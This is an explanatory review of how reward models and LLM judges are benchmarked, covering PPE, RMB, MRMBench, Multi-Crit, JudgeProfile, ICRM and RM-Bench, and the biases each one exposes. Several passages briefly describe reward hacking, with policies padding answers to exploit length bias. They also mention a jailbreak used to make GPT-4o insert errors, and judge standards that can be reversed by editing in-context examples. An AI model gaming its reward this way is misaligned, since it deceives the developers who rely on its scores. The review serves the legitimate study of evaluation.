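The second check matters because reinforcement learning uses the size of score differences as well as their order. With the first set of scores, a policy gains more by switching from violet to red than by switching from brown to violet. Training would therefore push the policy more strongly toward always saying "red" than away from a wrong answer. Ordinary ranking accuracy can't detect this problem. The check also works for reward models that score on different scales, because it compares two gaps from the same judge.

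### Planted errors and natural errors

Benchmark builders can plant errors deliberately, for instance by telling a model to get a fact wrong, or they can use natural errors, which a model makes while trying to answer well. Planted errors are easy to produce, and the builders know the answer is wrong because they asked for it to be. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, object that this method biases what the errors look like and where they occur. During training, a judge scores the policy's attempts to answer well, which contain different kinds of errors. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), contains no planted errors.

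Malik and colleagues built versions of the Factuality domain with natural errors only, planted errors only, and a mixture, and found that natural errors were the hardest for reward models. One wrong answer in the domain, about the rules of cricket, explains that Test matches award a "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting a six. A judge may be able to reject that answer without knowing much about cricket. A model's own mistake is more likely to be one that other models, including the judge, would also make.

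The team still kept the mixture, in which somewhat less than half of the errors are natural, because natural errors alone would have produced too few items. The Factuality score therefore partly reflects how well a judge spots planted errors, and probably overstates how well the judge would do on a policy's own mistakes.

Natural errors also have a weakness, since the right and wrong answers may differ in other ways. In Long-form RewardBench, many chosen answers come from large proprietary models, while the rejected ones come mostly from smaller models, so a judge could do well by recognising the more polished writer. Chosen answers are also longer on average, at 1,463 tokens against 1,013 in the question-answering category, although Huang and colleagues argue that extra detail is often a real merit in long answers. The cleanest solution is to take right and wrong answers from the same model,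 as PPE does for its checked answers. For Factuality, Malik and colleagues compared this with mixing answers from different models and found no clear difference in difficulty.

Planted errors work best in controlled experiments. To test whether judges miss errors in long texts, Huang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 answer 100 prompts at eight lengths, from about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They inserted false or harmful statements into one copy of each answer and similar but true or harmless statements at the same places in the other. Without the matching insertions, a judge could have identified the bad copy just by noticing an interruption.

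The 7,200 resulting pairs revealed different weaknesses in the two judges tested. GPT-4o became less accurate as answers got longer, and it missed more errors in the middle than at the beginning or end. A Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters was less affected by length, but it was best at catching errors near the end. This would have been hard to show with natural errors, because nobody controls where they occur. The experiment included only one judge of each type, so the results may not hold for other prompted judges or reward models.

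### Votes and sampled answers in PPE

Frick and colleagues built PPE from two sets of items. The first contains 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, each comparing answers from two of 20 popular models. The prompts are in more than 121 languages, with a little over half in English. Most of the models had been through RLHF, which should make their answers harder to tell apart. The team removed conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged as potentially harmful, so the votes offer little evidence about harmlessness.

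The main score on this set is ranking accuracy, the share of votes, excluding ties, that the judge agrees with. Each vote also records which models wrote the answers, so Frick and colleagues can compare the judge's ranking of the 20 models with the voters' ranking. The two measures can rank judges differently. On English prompts, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had the lowest accuracy of any judge, 55.2%, yet its ranking of the models correlated at 0.88 with the voters'. InternLM2-7B-Reward had an accuracy of 61.0% but a correlation of only 0.80. Errors on single answers can average out over hundreds of comparisons. Frick, Li and colleagues suggest in *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, a shorter account of the benchmark, that accuracy may suit judges used for training, and ranking correlation may suit judges used to compare finished models.

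The second set has 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each, or 81,760 answers in all. The prompts come from five public benchmarks that cover general knowledge, maths, graduate-level science, coding and instruction following. Four models produced the answers, but all 32 answers to any one prompt come from the same model. A program marks each answer as correct or incorrect.

With few exceptions, Frick and colleagues kept only prompts that the model answered correctly between 10% and 90% of the time. The choice of judge hardly matters if nearly every answer is correct. If almost none are, the few correct ones may be lucky guesses at a multiple-choice question, supported by nonsensical reasoning, and the benchmark would penalise a judge for sensibly rejecting them.

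The errors in the answers are natural, although Frick and colleagues did influence how the models answered. Some models kept producing nearly identical programs on the coding questions, so the team told the models to write comments explaining each part of the code. This made the answers longer and more varied.

With 32 answers per prompt, one can plot a best-of-K curve, where K plays the same role as N in best-of-N sampling. For each K from 1 to 32, one draws K of the answers at random, keeps the one the judge scores highest, and records whether it is correct. The curve's value at K is the fraction of correct picks, averaged over many draws and prompts.

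Suppose 30% of a model's answers to a prompt are correct, and a judge picks one of K answers. At K = 1 there is only one answer to pick, so every judge scores 30%. A perfect judge succeeds whenever at least one of the K answers is correct, which happens with probability 1 − 0.7^K, or about 76% at K = 4 and 94% at K = 8. A judge that chooses at random scores 30% at every K. Real judges usually score between the random judge and the perfect one.

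A real judge's curve can also turn downwards. Adding answers raises the chance that one is correct, but also the chance that the judge overrates a wrong one. Once the second effect dominates, more answers make the result worse, which is a small-scale version of reward hacking. Frick and colleagues saw this in many reward models on the coding questions.

They therefore report the curve's highest point, its final point, and the average squared distance from a perfect judge's results. On answers from Claude 3 Haiku, InternLM2-7B-Reward averaged 56.5% at its best and 46.2% at K = 32, while Athene-RM-70B fell only from 63.3% to 60.5%. A test with two or four answers per prompt would miss most of this difference, because the worst of the overrated answers may appear only once in 32 attempts.

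Prompted judges are too expensive to run on 32 answers at a time, so Frick and colleagues tested them on five pairs of answers from each prompt. Each pair had one correct and one incorrect answer, and the measure was ordinary ranking accuracy. They ran the reward models on the same pairs for comparison.

### Where prompts and labels come from

Like RewardBench 2, *RMB* draws mainly on WildChat, but it relies on GPT-4 Turbo for its labels. Zhou and colleagues sorted about 3,200 prompts into 49 scenarios, 37 for helpfulness and 12 for harmlessness, and dropped prompts that a weak model could handle. Fourteen models answered the prompts. For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo listed up to five features of a good answer, then graded every answer from 1 to 5 against that list. The team avoided easy comparisons by pairing answers whose grades differed by less than 2.5 points.

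This method can cover distinctions that no program could check. If two answers to a request for private information are equally harmless, RMB ranks the one that offers suitable guidance above the one that simply refuses. But the labels are noisier, and answers with close grades are the most likely to be in the wrong order. Human annotators agreed with the labels on 75.4% of helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of harmlessness pairs. The annotators agreed with each other 86% of the time on harmlessness, so GPT-4 Turbo seems to be a less reliable labeller there than a second person would be.

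Huang and colleagues also used a language model to label most of Long-form RewardBench, but had a second model check the labels. GPT-4o wrote weighted criteria for each prompt and graded the answers against them. Gemini 2.5 Pro then had to confirm that the chosen answer was better than each of the three rejected ones. Reasoning questions were an exception, since a rule could check the final result. They couldn't find three wrong answers for every right one, so each reasoning item has only one of each. Guessing therefore gets 50% on reasoning and 25% elsewhere in the benchmark, which makes a score of 70% less impressive on reasoning.

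| Benchmark | Prompts | Answers | Labels | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | Mostly unreleased user questions | 20 models, some told to make errors | Programs, language models and manual review | One right, three wrong |
| PPE, votes | Chatbot Arena questions | 20 models | Visitors' votes | Pairs |
| PPE, correctness | Five public benchmarks | 32 per prompt from one model | Programs | Best-of-K curves and pairs |
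| RMB | Public user questions | 14 models | GPT-4 Turbo's grades | Pairs and lists |
| Long-form RewardBench | Existing datasets | More than 15 models | GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, or a rule | One right, three wrong; pairs for reasoning |

Reusing old prompts that come with known answers makes labeling much easier. Frick and colleagues could label tens of thousands of answers automatically because other researchers had already written the tests. But developers often evaluate the trained policy on the same public benchmarks, or have trained a judge on them. A judge may then seem to predict the policy's performance partly because the same questions appear in both the judge's benchmark and the policy's evaluation.

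Unseen prompts avoid that overlap, but somebody has to establish the right answers from scratch, which limits the number of items. RewardBench 2 has 160 items for precise instruction following. If a judge scores 40% on them, the standard error is about 4 points, so a 5-point lead over another judge could easily be due to chance. Prompts also stop being unseen once the benchmark is public. Frick and colleagues can replace their votes with new ones from Chatbot Arena, but a new edition of RewardBench 2 would need another round of manual checking.

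Whether to label test items by verified correctness or by human votes depends on what the judge is for. PPE includes a crude baseline, NaiveVerbosityModel, that favours longer answers. It matched 61.3% of the votes on English prompts, slightly more than ArmoRM's 60.9%. On pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer, the baseline averaged 46% accuracy and ArmoRM 61%. Votes alone would not have separated the two judges, but they do contain some information about clarity and tone, which correctness labels miss.

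Some labels fall between these two kinds. Malik and colleagues present RewardBench 2 as a test of accuracy rather than preference, but its Factuality labels, which cover a quarter of the prompts, are based on agreement between two language models and spot checks by the team. These labels are better supported than a single model's judgment, but they aren't verified the way a unit test verifies code.

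For tasks that a program can check, developers can use PPE's method with the policy they intend to train. They sample 32 answers to each prompt, check them, and see which ones the judge prefers. The items then contain the kinds of mistakes the judge will face, at least at the start of training.

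## Testing each objective separately and when objectives conflict

RewardBench 2 and PPE give most test items a single overall label. A developer training towards several objectives also needs to know how well a judge does on each, and which one it favours when they conflict.

How a judge can be tested depends on its type. A developer can ask a prompted judge to compare two answers on clarity alone, then on correctness alone, but a dedicated reward model accepts no such instructions and returns one score. *IF-RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well judges assess instruction following, therefore has prompted judges check each constraint in a prompt and rank the answers overall, while reward models only rank them. One reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, produced rankings with an average correlation of only 0.13 with the correct ones, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same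 order. An overall ranking doesn't show which constraints the model overlooks.

### Reading objectives from a reward model's internal state

MRMBench avoids this problem by testing the internal state from which the reward model computes its score, a list of up to several thousand numbers, instead of the score itself. Huo and colleagues freeze the reward model and train a small linear classifier to predict a label from that state. For harmlessness, they train the classifier on 12,215 labeled answers and use its accuracy on 1,000 new ones as the reward model's result. They repeat this for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Because only the classifier is trained, testing a model with 8 billion parameters on harmlessness takes about 40 minutes on two GPUs.

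These are some of the accuracies (%) on the hard version, which has three labels per objective:

| Model | Harmless | Helpful | Correct | Coherent | Complex | Verbose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 75.0 | 52.1 | 72.5 | 60.5 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 82.3 | 69.6 | 50.5 | 69.2 | 69.0 | 65.8 |
| GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | 87.3 | 71.8 | 51.5 | 68.6 | 59.6 | 63.0 |
| ArmoRM | 81.4 | 67.7 | 44.9 | 69.0 | 58.4 | 62.9 |
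| FsfairX-LLaMA-3-RM | 81.4 | 67.7 | 44.9 | 69.0 | 58.4 | 62.9 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 75.6 | 64.1 | 46.5 | 67.6 | 56.1 | 61.9 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 79.3 | 71.7 | 28.2 | 21.4 | 38.2 | 62.5 |

In Huo and colleagues' full results, no reward model leads on all six objectives, but URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B is among the top six of 35 models on every one. Their conclusion that no model ranks high on all six is therefore too strong.

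Some of the accuracies may also be high mainly because one label is much more common than the other. On the easy version, which has two labels per objective, eleven of the 35 models score exactly 90.9% on complexity. About 87% of the training answers for that task are labeled "basic", so these classifiers may be calling almost every answer basic. Two unrelated small reward models, RM-Gemma-2B and one built on OpenLLaMA, get nearly identical results on all six easy tasks and average about 74%. If both classifiers mostly give the most common label, 74% is roughly what a classifier would get by ignoring the answers, and the best model averages only 80.6%. On the hard version, RM-Mistral-7B scores 21.4% on coherence, below the 33% expected from random guessing, which suggests that the classifier trained badly.

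A bigger limitation is that a classifier can only show that the internal state contains information, which the score may not use. ArmoRM and FsfairX-LLaMA-3-RM have identical results in the table because Wang and colleagues built ArmoRM on FsfairX and kept its internals frozen. The two models turn the internal state into a score differently, which made a difference of over 5 points on RewardBench, but MRMBench can't detect this. The internal state of LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, already contains most of the information that the classifiers find in reward models. High accuracy on verbosity also doesn't show whether a reward model gives higher scores to long answers or short ones.

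Huo and colleagues try to identify which objectives a score relies on with a method they call inference-time probing. They average the internal states of answers with the same label, then measure how far a new answer's state lies from each average. They take a short distance to the harmlessness averages as a sign that the score relies on harmlessness. But the distance describes the internal state rather than the scoring layer, so it doesn't settle which objectives the score relies on. It does seem to help identify unreliable scores. During PPO training, ignoring answers far from every average raised the policy's win rate by 5 or 6 points, while ignoring the same number at random didn't help.

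MRMBench scores correlated strongly with the quality of trained policies in Huo and colleagues' own experiments. But the method needs access to a model's internals, so it can't test judges available only through a company's interface.

### Asking about one criterion at a time

The alternative is to test a judge through its verdicts, which also works for closed models. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) does this for judges of tasks that combine images and text. It has 425 prompts with two answers each. Of the prompts, 299 are open-ended, such as a request to describe a photograph, and 126 are reasoning problems with a checkable result. Annotators compared the answers on up to five criteria, one at a time. For open-ended prompts, the criteria were completeness, use of visible details, factual accuracy, expressiveness and clarity. For reasoning problems, they included logic, exploration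 of alternatives and conciseness.

This produced 1,425 judgments, with 782 pairs of criteria that favour different answers. For example, one solution might explore more alternatives while the other is more concise. The team mostly chose prompts with such conflicts, so their frequency can't be used to estimate how common conflicts are in ordinary data, unlike the conflict rates measured on HelpSteer. Three annotators judged each criterion, and the team kept a label only if all three agreed, or if two agreed and the third called a tie.

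Xiong and colleagues report three measures besides ordinary accuracy on each criterion:

- **Pluralistic accuracy** is the share of items on which the judge is right on every criterion.
- **Trade-off sensitivity** is the share of items with a conflict on which the judge picks different answers for at least one pair of conflicting criteria, whether or not its picks are right.
- **Conflict matching rate** is the share of conflicting pairs of criteria on which the judge gets both right.

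Suppose annotators prefer answer A for completeness and clarity, and answer B for factual accuracy. Accuracy then conflicts with completeness and also with clarity, which makes two conflicting pairs. Four judges could score as follows:

| Verdicts on completeness, accuracy, clarity | Criteria right | Passes pluralistic accuracy | Passes trade-off sensitivity | Conflicts matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
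| A, B, A | 3 of 3 | Yes | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| A, B, B | 2 of 3 | No | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| A, A, A | 2 of 3 | No | No | 0 of 2 |
| B, A, B | 0 of 3 | No | Yes | 0 of 2 |

A judge that always picks A gets two criteria right but misses both conflicts. A judge that gets every criterion wrong can still pass on trade-off sensitivity, and one that flips a coin for each criterion would pass on 75% of items like this. A high trade-off sensitivity score therefore means little without the conflict matching rate, on which coin flips score 25%.

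Xiong and colleagues tested 25 models. The best results were:

| Measure | Open-ended prompts | Reasoning prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Pluralistic accuracy | o4-mini, 32.8% | o4-mini, 53.2% |
| Trade-off sensitivity | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 66.5% | GPT-4o, 84.4% |
| Conflict matching rate | GPT-4o, 44.9% | o4-mini, 65.8% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. The low 32.8% figure mostly reflects ordinary errors adding up, rather than some special difficulty with multiple criteria. On open-ended prompts, o4-mini was right on about 70% of individual criteria, and the average item has a little over three. If its errors were independent, it would get every criterion right on about 30% of items.

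The conflict matching rate is better evidence of such a difficulty. If its errors were independent, o4-mini would match about 49% of open-ended conflicts (0.70²), but it matched 43.1%. This small shortfall suggests that its verdict on one criterion influences its verdict on another, or that it is less accurate on items with conflicts. The shortfall is much larger for UnifiedReward-7B, a model trained as a judge. It was right on 55% of open-ended criteria, so independent errors would give a matching rate of about 30%, but it matched only 8.4% of conflicts. On more than 80% of the items with a conflict, it didn't pick different answers for any of the conflicting criteria. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the chat model it was built on, matched 17.3% of conflicts.

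Xiong and colleagues attribute this effect to training on overall preferences, which would teach a judge to pick a winner and then favour it on every criterion. That is plausible, but R1-Reward, another judge trained from the same chat model, improved slightly to 20.4%. A developer who plans to use a judge's separate grades as separate rewards should check for this effect, because grades that all follow one overall impression give the policy only one objective.

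The way Xiong and colleagues chose items may also distort comparisons between judges. They discarded pairs on which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed about the overall winner. This makes the test harder in general, but probably hardest for those three models, because it removes items that all three would have got right.

### Separating attribute judgments from their weights

A judge can compare two answers correctly on every criterion and still make the wrong overall choice for the developer, because it may weigh the criteria differently than the developer would. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "perception", a judge's comparison of two answers on one attribute, such as clarity or warmth, from "prioritization", the weight that attribute has in the judge's overall choice.

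Twenty-one language models each compared 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets. For each pair, a model chose an overall winner, then judged which answer had more of each of 87 attributes. Each model answered every attribute question twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and only verdicts that stayed the same counted. The attribute questions took 182.7 million calls to the models.

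To estimate the weights, they fitted a logistic model to each judge's own choices:

P(judge prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇

Each d is +1 if the judge finds more of that attribute in answer A, −1 if it finds more in B, and 0 if its verdict is unclear or changes with the order of the answers. Each w is the weight of an attribute, and b is a general leaning towards A or B. In one of Cao and colleagues' examples, judges agree that workout plan A is more insightful and plan B more specific. Suppose one judge gives insight a weight of 1.0 and specificity 0.4. If the other terms are zero, z is 0.6 and the judge has a 65% probability of preferring A. For a second judge with these weights swapped, z is −0.6 and the probability is 35%. The two judges will disagree about the winner more often than not, even though they agree about both attributes.

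Judges that choose different winners often seem to agree on most attributes but weigh them differently. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons that counted, compared with 91.9% when they chose the same winner. These figures exclude two small models that mostly picked whichever answer was in a particular position. The fitted weights were stable when the team re-estimated them on different halves of a judge's data, but the correlation between different judges' weights averaged only 0.61. Gemma-3-27B, for instance, gave empathy more weight than correctness.

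Judges mostly agree about attributes, but they agree less on some of the attributes that matter most. When judges chose different winners, they agreed on 91.5% of comparisons of harmfulness, but on only 66.0% for the correctness of the final answer and 64.2% for factual accuracy. Random choices would agree 50% of the time. Differences in how judges weight the attributes can't explain these disagreements about facts.

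The 85.9% agreement figure also leaves out most of the data. When two judges chose different winners, both gave a stable verdict on only 22% of attribute comparisons. Counting verdicts from a single order lowered agreement to 69.5%. With "no clear verdict" counted as an answer, agreement beyond chance was lower for attributes than for overall choices. Judges therefore agree well when both see a clear difference between answers, but less well on whether there is one.

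The weights are also useful for adapting a judge. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute verdicts and fitted new weights to each dataset's labels. Average agreement with the labels on held-out pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. Some of the gain came from RM-Bench, where clear style differences between answers make the labels easy to predict. Without RM-Bench, the average gain was 4.0 points.

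For four judges, they also compared new weights with fine-tuning and with a written rubric:

| Judge | Original accuracy | Fine-tuned, 256 labels | New weights, 256 labels | Fine-tuned, all labels | New weights, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8% | 65.7% | 67.8% | 72.9% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7% | 66.4% | 70.8% | 73.5% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8% | 71.0% | 72.5% | 75.7% | 74.3% |
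| Llama-4-Scout | 66.9% | 64.8% | 70.2% | 68.5% | 72.0% |

The 256 labels are per dataset, so the total is 4,352. New weights work better with few labels, but fine-tuning works better for three of the four judges when all 35,156 are available. One likely reason is that each dataset gets a single set of weights, so safety can't count more on one prompt than on another. ArmoRM's gate is meant to allow that variation.

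A rubric naming the six most important attributes helped all four judges, but reweighting the same six helped three judges more and the fourth about as much. Using six attributes instead of all 87 kept most of the gain and cut the number of calls a judge needs to compare two answers from 174 to 12.

### One reward model for helpfulness and harmlessness

A developer can adjust the weights only if the judge gives a separate verdict on each objective. An ordinary reward model has to fit every objective into one score during training. To study the effect of this, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 small reward models on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset with separate helpfulness and harmlessness parts. They trained a third of the models on the helpfulness part, a third on the harmlessness part, and a third on both. They used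 six base models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, with three training runs for each combination of base model and training data.

| Test items | Trained on harmlessness | Trained on helpfulness | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, should refuse | 98.7% | 11.5% | 86.1% |
| XSTest, should respond | 5.8% | 91.4% | 63.9% |
| Dangerous requests | 95.8% | 0.2% | 41.6% |
| Offensive requests | 99.0% | 18.7% | 87.0% |
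| AlpacaEval, easy | 17.8% | 87.4% | 88.4% |
| LLMBar, answers to a similar question | 74.3% | 23.5% | 21.4% |

XSTest contains harmful prompts and harmless prompts that look alarming. Tanwar and Atanasova emphasise that models trained on both objectives often do worse than specialised ones. But on XSTest, each specialised model does well on one half simply because it nearly always prefers the same kind of response, either a refusal or an answer. Averaged over the two halves, the specialised models score 52% and 51%, close to chance, while the models trained on both objectives score 75%. Training on both more clearly hurts performance on dangerous requests, where these models prefer the refusal only 41.6% of the time.

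Tanwar and Atanasova also measure "behavioural retention". Of the items that at least one specialised model gets right, this is the share that the model trained on both objectives also gets right. Retention averages 57% on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks. But the specialised models often prefer opposite answers, so one of them is usually right. Retention is therefore close to the plain accuracy of the models trained on both objectives, which was 50% and 61%, and adds little evidence that the objectives interfere with each other.

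They also conclude that harmlessness training makes a model more robust to misleading answers, because the harmlessness models did best on LLMBar's adversarial items. A simpler explanation is that the harmlessness models tend to prefer less polished answers. These models preferred the worse answer on 82% of AlpacaEval's easy items, and the wrong answers in LLMBar's adversarial items are often the more polished ones. A model with this tendency would do badly on AlpacaEval and well on LLMBar without being robust.

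Their analysis of the models' internals gives better evidence of interference. They identified the 10% of neurons (the network's individual units) that were most active on each objective's data. The helpfulness and harmlessness models shared about 50% of these neurons, compared with 30% for neurons chosen at random. In the models trained on both objectives, switching off the shared neurons lowered accuracy by 10.0 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the neurons specific to one objective lowered it by at most 1.2 points. Given that overlap, the shared group is roughly twice as large as either specific group, but size alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

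They then copied the activity of the shared neurons from each specialised model into the model trained on both, to see whether the two changes moved accuracy in the same direction. On a scale from −1 (always opposite) to +1 (always the same), the result on harmlessness tasks was −0.5, compared with +0.375 for random neurons. This suggests that the two objectives compete for the same neurons. On helpfulness tasks the result was −0.04, too close to zero to show much. All these models are tiny by current standards, and a larger network may have enough capacity to handle the objectives with separate neurons.

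### Steering the trade-off with examples

*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) presents ICRM, a reward model that takes a set of example preference pairs as input before it scores an answer. A developer can change the model's scoring standard by changing the examples, so the trade-off between objectives is not fixed during training.

ICRM outputs a utility and a confidence for each answer. The difference in utility between two answers gives the probability that one beats the other, through the Bradley-Terry formula. The confidence controls how tightly the model's estimate concentrates around that probability. During training, a penalty pulls the estimate towards a uniform distribution, in which every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The penalty weakens as the number of examples, N, grows. In the version that Hong and colleagues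 selected, the loss for a training pair is lowest when the chosen answer's probability of winning is (1 + 10N) / (2 + 10N), which is 92% with one example and 98% with four. An ordinary reward model can always reduce its loss by pushing the probability closer to 100%.

To test the trade-off, Hong and colleagues used two sets of safety items from RM-Bench, one where the judge should prefer a response and one where it should prefer a refusal. They drew examples from both sets in five proportions, from all refusals to all responses. As the share of response examples rose, accuracy rose on the "should respond" items and fell on the "should refuse" items.

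The hypervolume summarises the results as the area that the five settings cover on a graph of one accuracy against the other. A setting with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8 covers a rectangle of 0.72. A second setting with accuracies of 0.7 and 0.95 adds a strip of 0.7 × 0.15, for a total of 0.825. The maximum is 1, for perfect accuracy on both. The version of ICRM built on Qwen3-4B scored 0.94 with four examples and 0.99 with 32.

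This test is easier than it appears because the two sets contain different prompts, so a judge that can tell a harmless request from a dangerous one can get both sets right without any trade-off. On PKU-SafeRLHF, which labels the same pairs of answers for helpfulness and for safety, the hypervolume was only 0.40. Some of that shortfall is unavoidable, because preferring the more helpful answer in a conflict pair means rejecting the safer one. On a test made up entirely of conflict pairs, the two accuracies would add up to 1 and the hypervolume couldn't exceed 0.5.

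The examples help a developer control ICRM more than they improve its accuracy. ICRM's average on RM-Bench rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64, but an ordinary reward model scored 70.2% with none. When the examples favoured harmful or dishonest answers, ICRM matched that preference with up to 89% accuracy, so anyone who can edit the examples can reverse the judge's standards.

### Training one score and several scores together

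Another approach is to train one model to give both an overall score and separate attribute scores. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, put two output layers on one language model. One layer learns the overall score from preference pairs in the usual way, and the other learns to predict attribute ratings, as ArmoRM does. Training minimises the sum of the two losses, so both shape the internal state the layers share. The preference pairs and attribute ratings don't need to cover the same answers.

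Both layers scored higher than models trained for one task alone. With 40,000 preference pairs and the HelpSteer2 ratings, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model's overall score on RewardBench rose from 64.2 to 71.0. For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the average attribute score rose from 66.0 to 79.9 on RewardBench and from 52.0 to 64.4 on RM-Bench. Some of the gain may come from having more data, because the joint model learned from both datasets and each comparison model from only one.

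Zhang and colleagues also report that their 7-billion-parameter model scores 89.0, compared with 88.8 for a 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same attribute ratings. They say the smaller model outperforms the larger one, but the result is better described as a tie, which is still good for a model a tenth of the size.

Joint training also worked better than combining two separately trained models. When Zhang and colleagues combined the scores of a single-score model and a multi-attribute model, best-of-N selection gave worse answers than it did with the single-score model alone, because the attribute model was too weak. The jointly trained model did better than either. Its overall score worked about as well alone as when averaged with its attribute scores, so a developer could train on attribute ratings and then use only the overall score. A larger reward model judged the answers in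 these tests, so the results don't show what people would prefer.

Zhang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why the overall score is enough. If r is an answer's overall score and m is the average of its attribute scores, then under their assumptions:

m ≥ c × r − ε

Here c and ε are constants that don't depend on the answer. When c is positive, a high overall score guarantees a minimum average across the attributes but not a minimum on each one, so an answer could still score badly on correctness if it did well on the other attributes. The theorem also assumes that the attribute ratings, taken together, don't conflict with the overall preference. This is reasonable for HelpSteer2, where helpfulness and correctness almost always rise together, but less so for objectives that often favour different answers. Neither of the attribute datasets in the study includes harmlessness ratings,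 so it's unclear whether joint training would have helped with the conflict that Tanwar and Atanasova found.

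## Testing for length and style bias

A judge's score for helpfulness or correctness can also depend on an answer's length, headings or bold text. If these affect the score too much, the judge scores a long wrong answer higher than a short correct one, and a policy trained on those scores learns to pad its answers.

### How judges come to favour long answers

Reward models' preference for longer answers comes mostly from their training data. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) trained reward models on three sets of preference pairs and measured how closely their scores tracked answer length. The correlations below are between score and length across eight answers to the same prompt. "Balanced" means the team dropped pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often.

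| Preference data | Longer answer chosen | Score–length correlation | Same, balanced data | Accuracy | Same, balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, human choices | 55.7% | 0.72 | −0.13 | 61.5% | 52.6% |
| StackExchange, upvotes | 59.6% | 0.55 | −0.09 | 70.0% | 61.9% |
| RLCD, generated dialogue | 63.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 | 80.0% | 73.1% |

A correlation of 0.72 means that length accounts for about half of the variation in scores (0.72² is 0.52). The training data favoured longer answers only slightly, so the reward models amplified this preference. The dataset with the smallest imbalance towards longer answers produced the highest correlation.

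Singhal and colleagues looked for the reason by tracking each pair during training. The reward model scored the two answers in most pairs almost equally. The pairs it learned to rank confidently were mostly ones where the longer answer had won, and its confident mistakes were mostly on pairs where the shorter answer had won. Length decides many comparisons because it is easy to detect, while the real reason for a preference is often subtle.

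Balancing removed the correlation on two datasets, but it left the WebGPT model barely better than chance. The team also tried adding pairs in which the model had to score an answer to the prompt above an answer to a different prompt. This cut the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.43 without lowering accuracy on any dataset.

Policies exploit reward models' bias toward longer answers. After PPO training with the WebGPT reward model, average answer length rose from 100 to 230 tokens. When Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained, compared with 27% for the dialogue data and 53% for StackExchange.

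They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. Language models acting as annotators preferred the resulting WebGPT answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% when the learned reward model was used. These annotators may favour length themselves, but that can't be the whole explanation, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons, even though those answers were longer still.

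### RM-Bench and its nine comparisons

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) varies style and correctness separately. It has 1,327 prompts: 529 in maths, 441 in safety, 228 in code and 129 in chat. Each prompt has a right and a wrong answer, and GPT-4o wrote nearly all of them, apart from the harmful answers in the safety section. For chat, Liu, Yao and colleagues used a jailbreak to make GPT-4o insert factual errors. For maths and code, they sampled repeatedly and kept one answer that passed an automatic check and one that failed.

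GPT-4o's answers tend to be long, with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold text. GPT-4o then removed the formatting to make a detailed plain-text version, and summarised that to make a concise one. In chat, the right answer averages 423 tokens with Markdown, 351 in plain text and 40 in the concise version.

One example shows the kind of mistake the benchmark tests for. The reward model URM-LLaMA-3-8B gave a score of 4.48 to a correct one-sentence explanation that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about "the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics" to the wrong version raised its score to 4.66, higher than the correct sentence's score.

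Three styles of right answer against three styles of wrong answer make nine comparisons per prompt. Here is an invented set of accuracies (%) for a judge that leans on style:

| Right answer | Wrong answer concise | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 72 | 40 | 30 |
| Detailed | 90 | 70 | 50 |
| Formatted | 96 | 84 | 68 |

RM-Bench averages these into three scores:

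- **Easy accuracy** covers the three cells below the diagonal, where the right answer also has the more elaborate style. Here it is (90 + 96 + 84) / 3, or 90%.
- **Normal accuracy** covers the diagonal, where the styles match. Here it is 70%.
- **Hard accuracy** covers the three cells above the diagonal, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. Here it is 40%.

This judge averages 67% overall, as would a judge that ignored style and scored 67% in every cell. But when the wrong answer looks better, this judge picks it most of the time.

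In the original results, the reward model BTRM-Qwen2-7B averaged 64.9% and the chat model SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct averaged 64.8%, so a leaderboard sorted by average would rank them next to each other. But BTRM-Qwen2-7B scored 90.7% on easy comparisons and 34.5% on hard ones, while SOLAR scored 57.5% and 69.4%. BTRM-Qwen2-7B heavily favoured elaborate answers, while SOLAR somewhat favoured plain ones.

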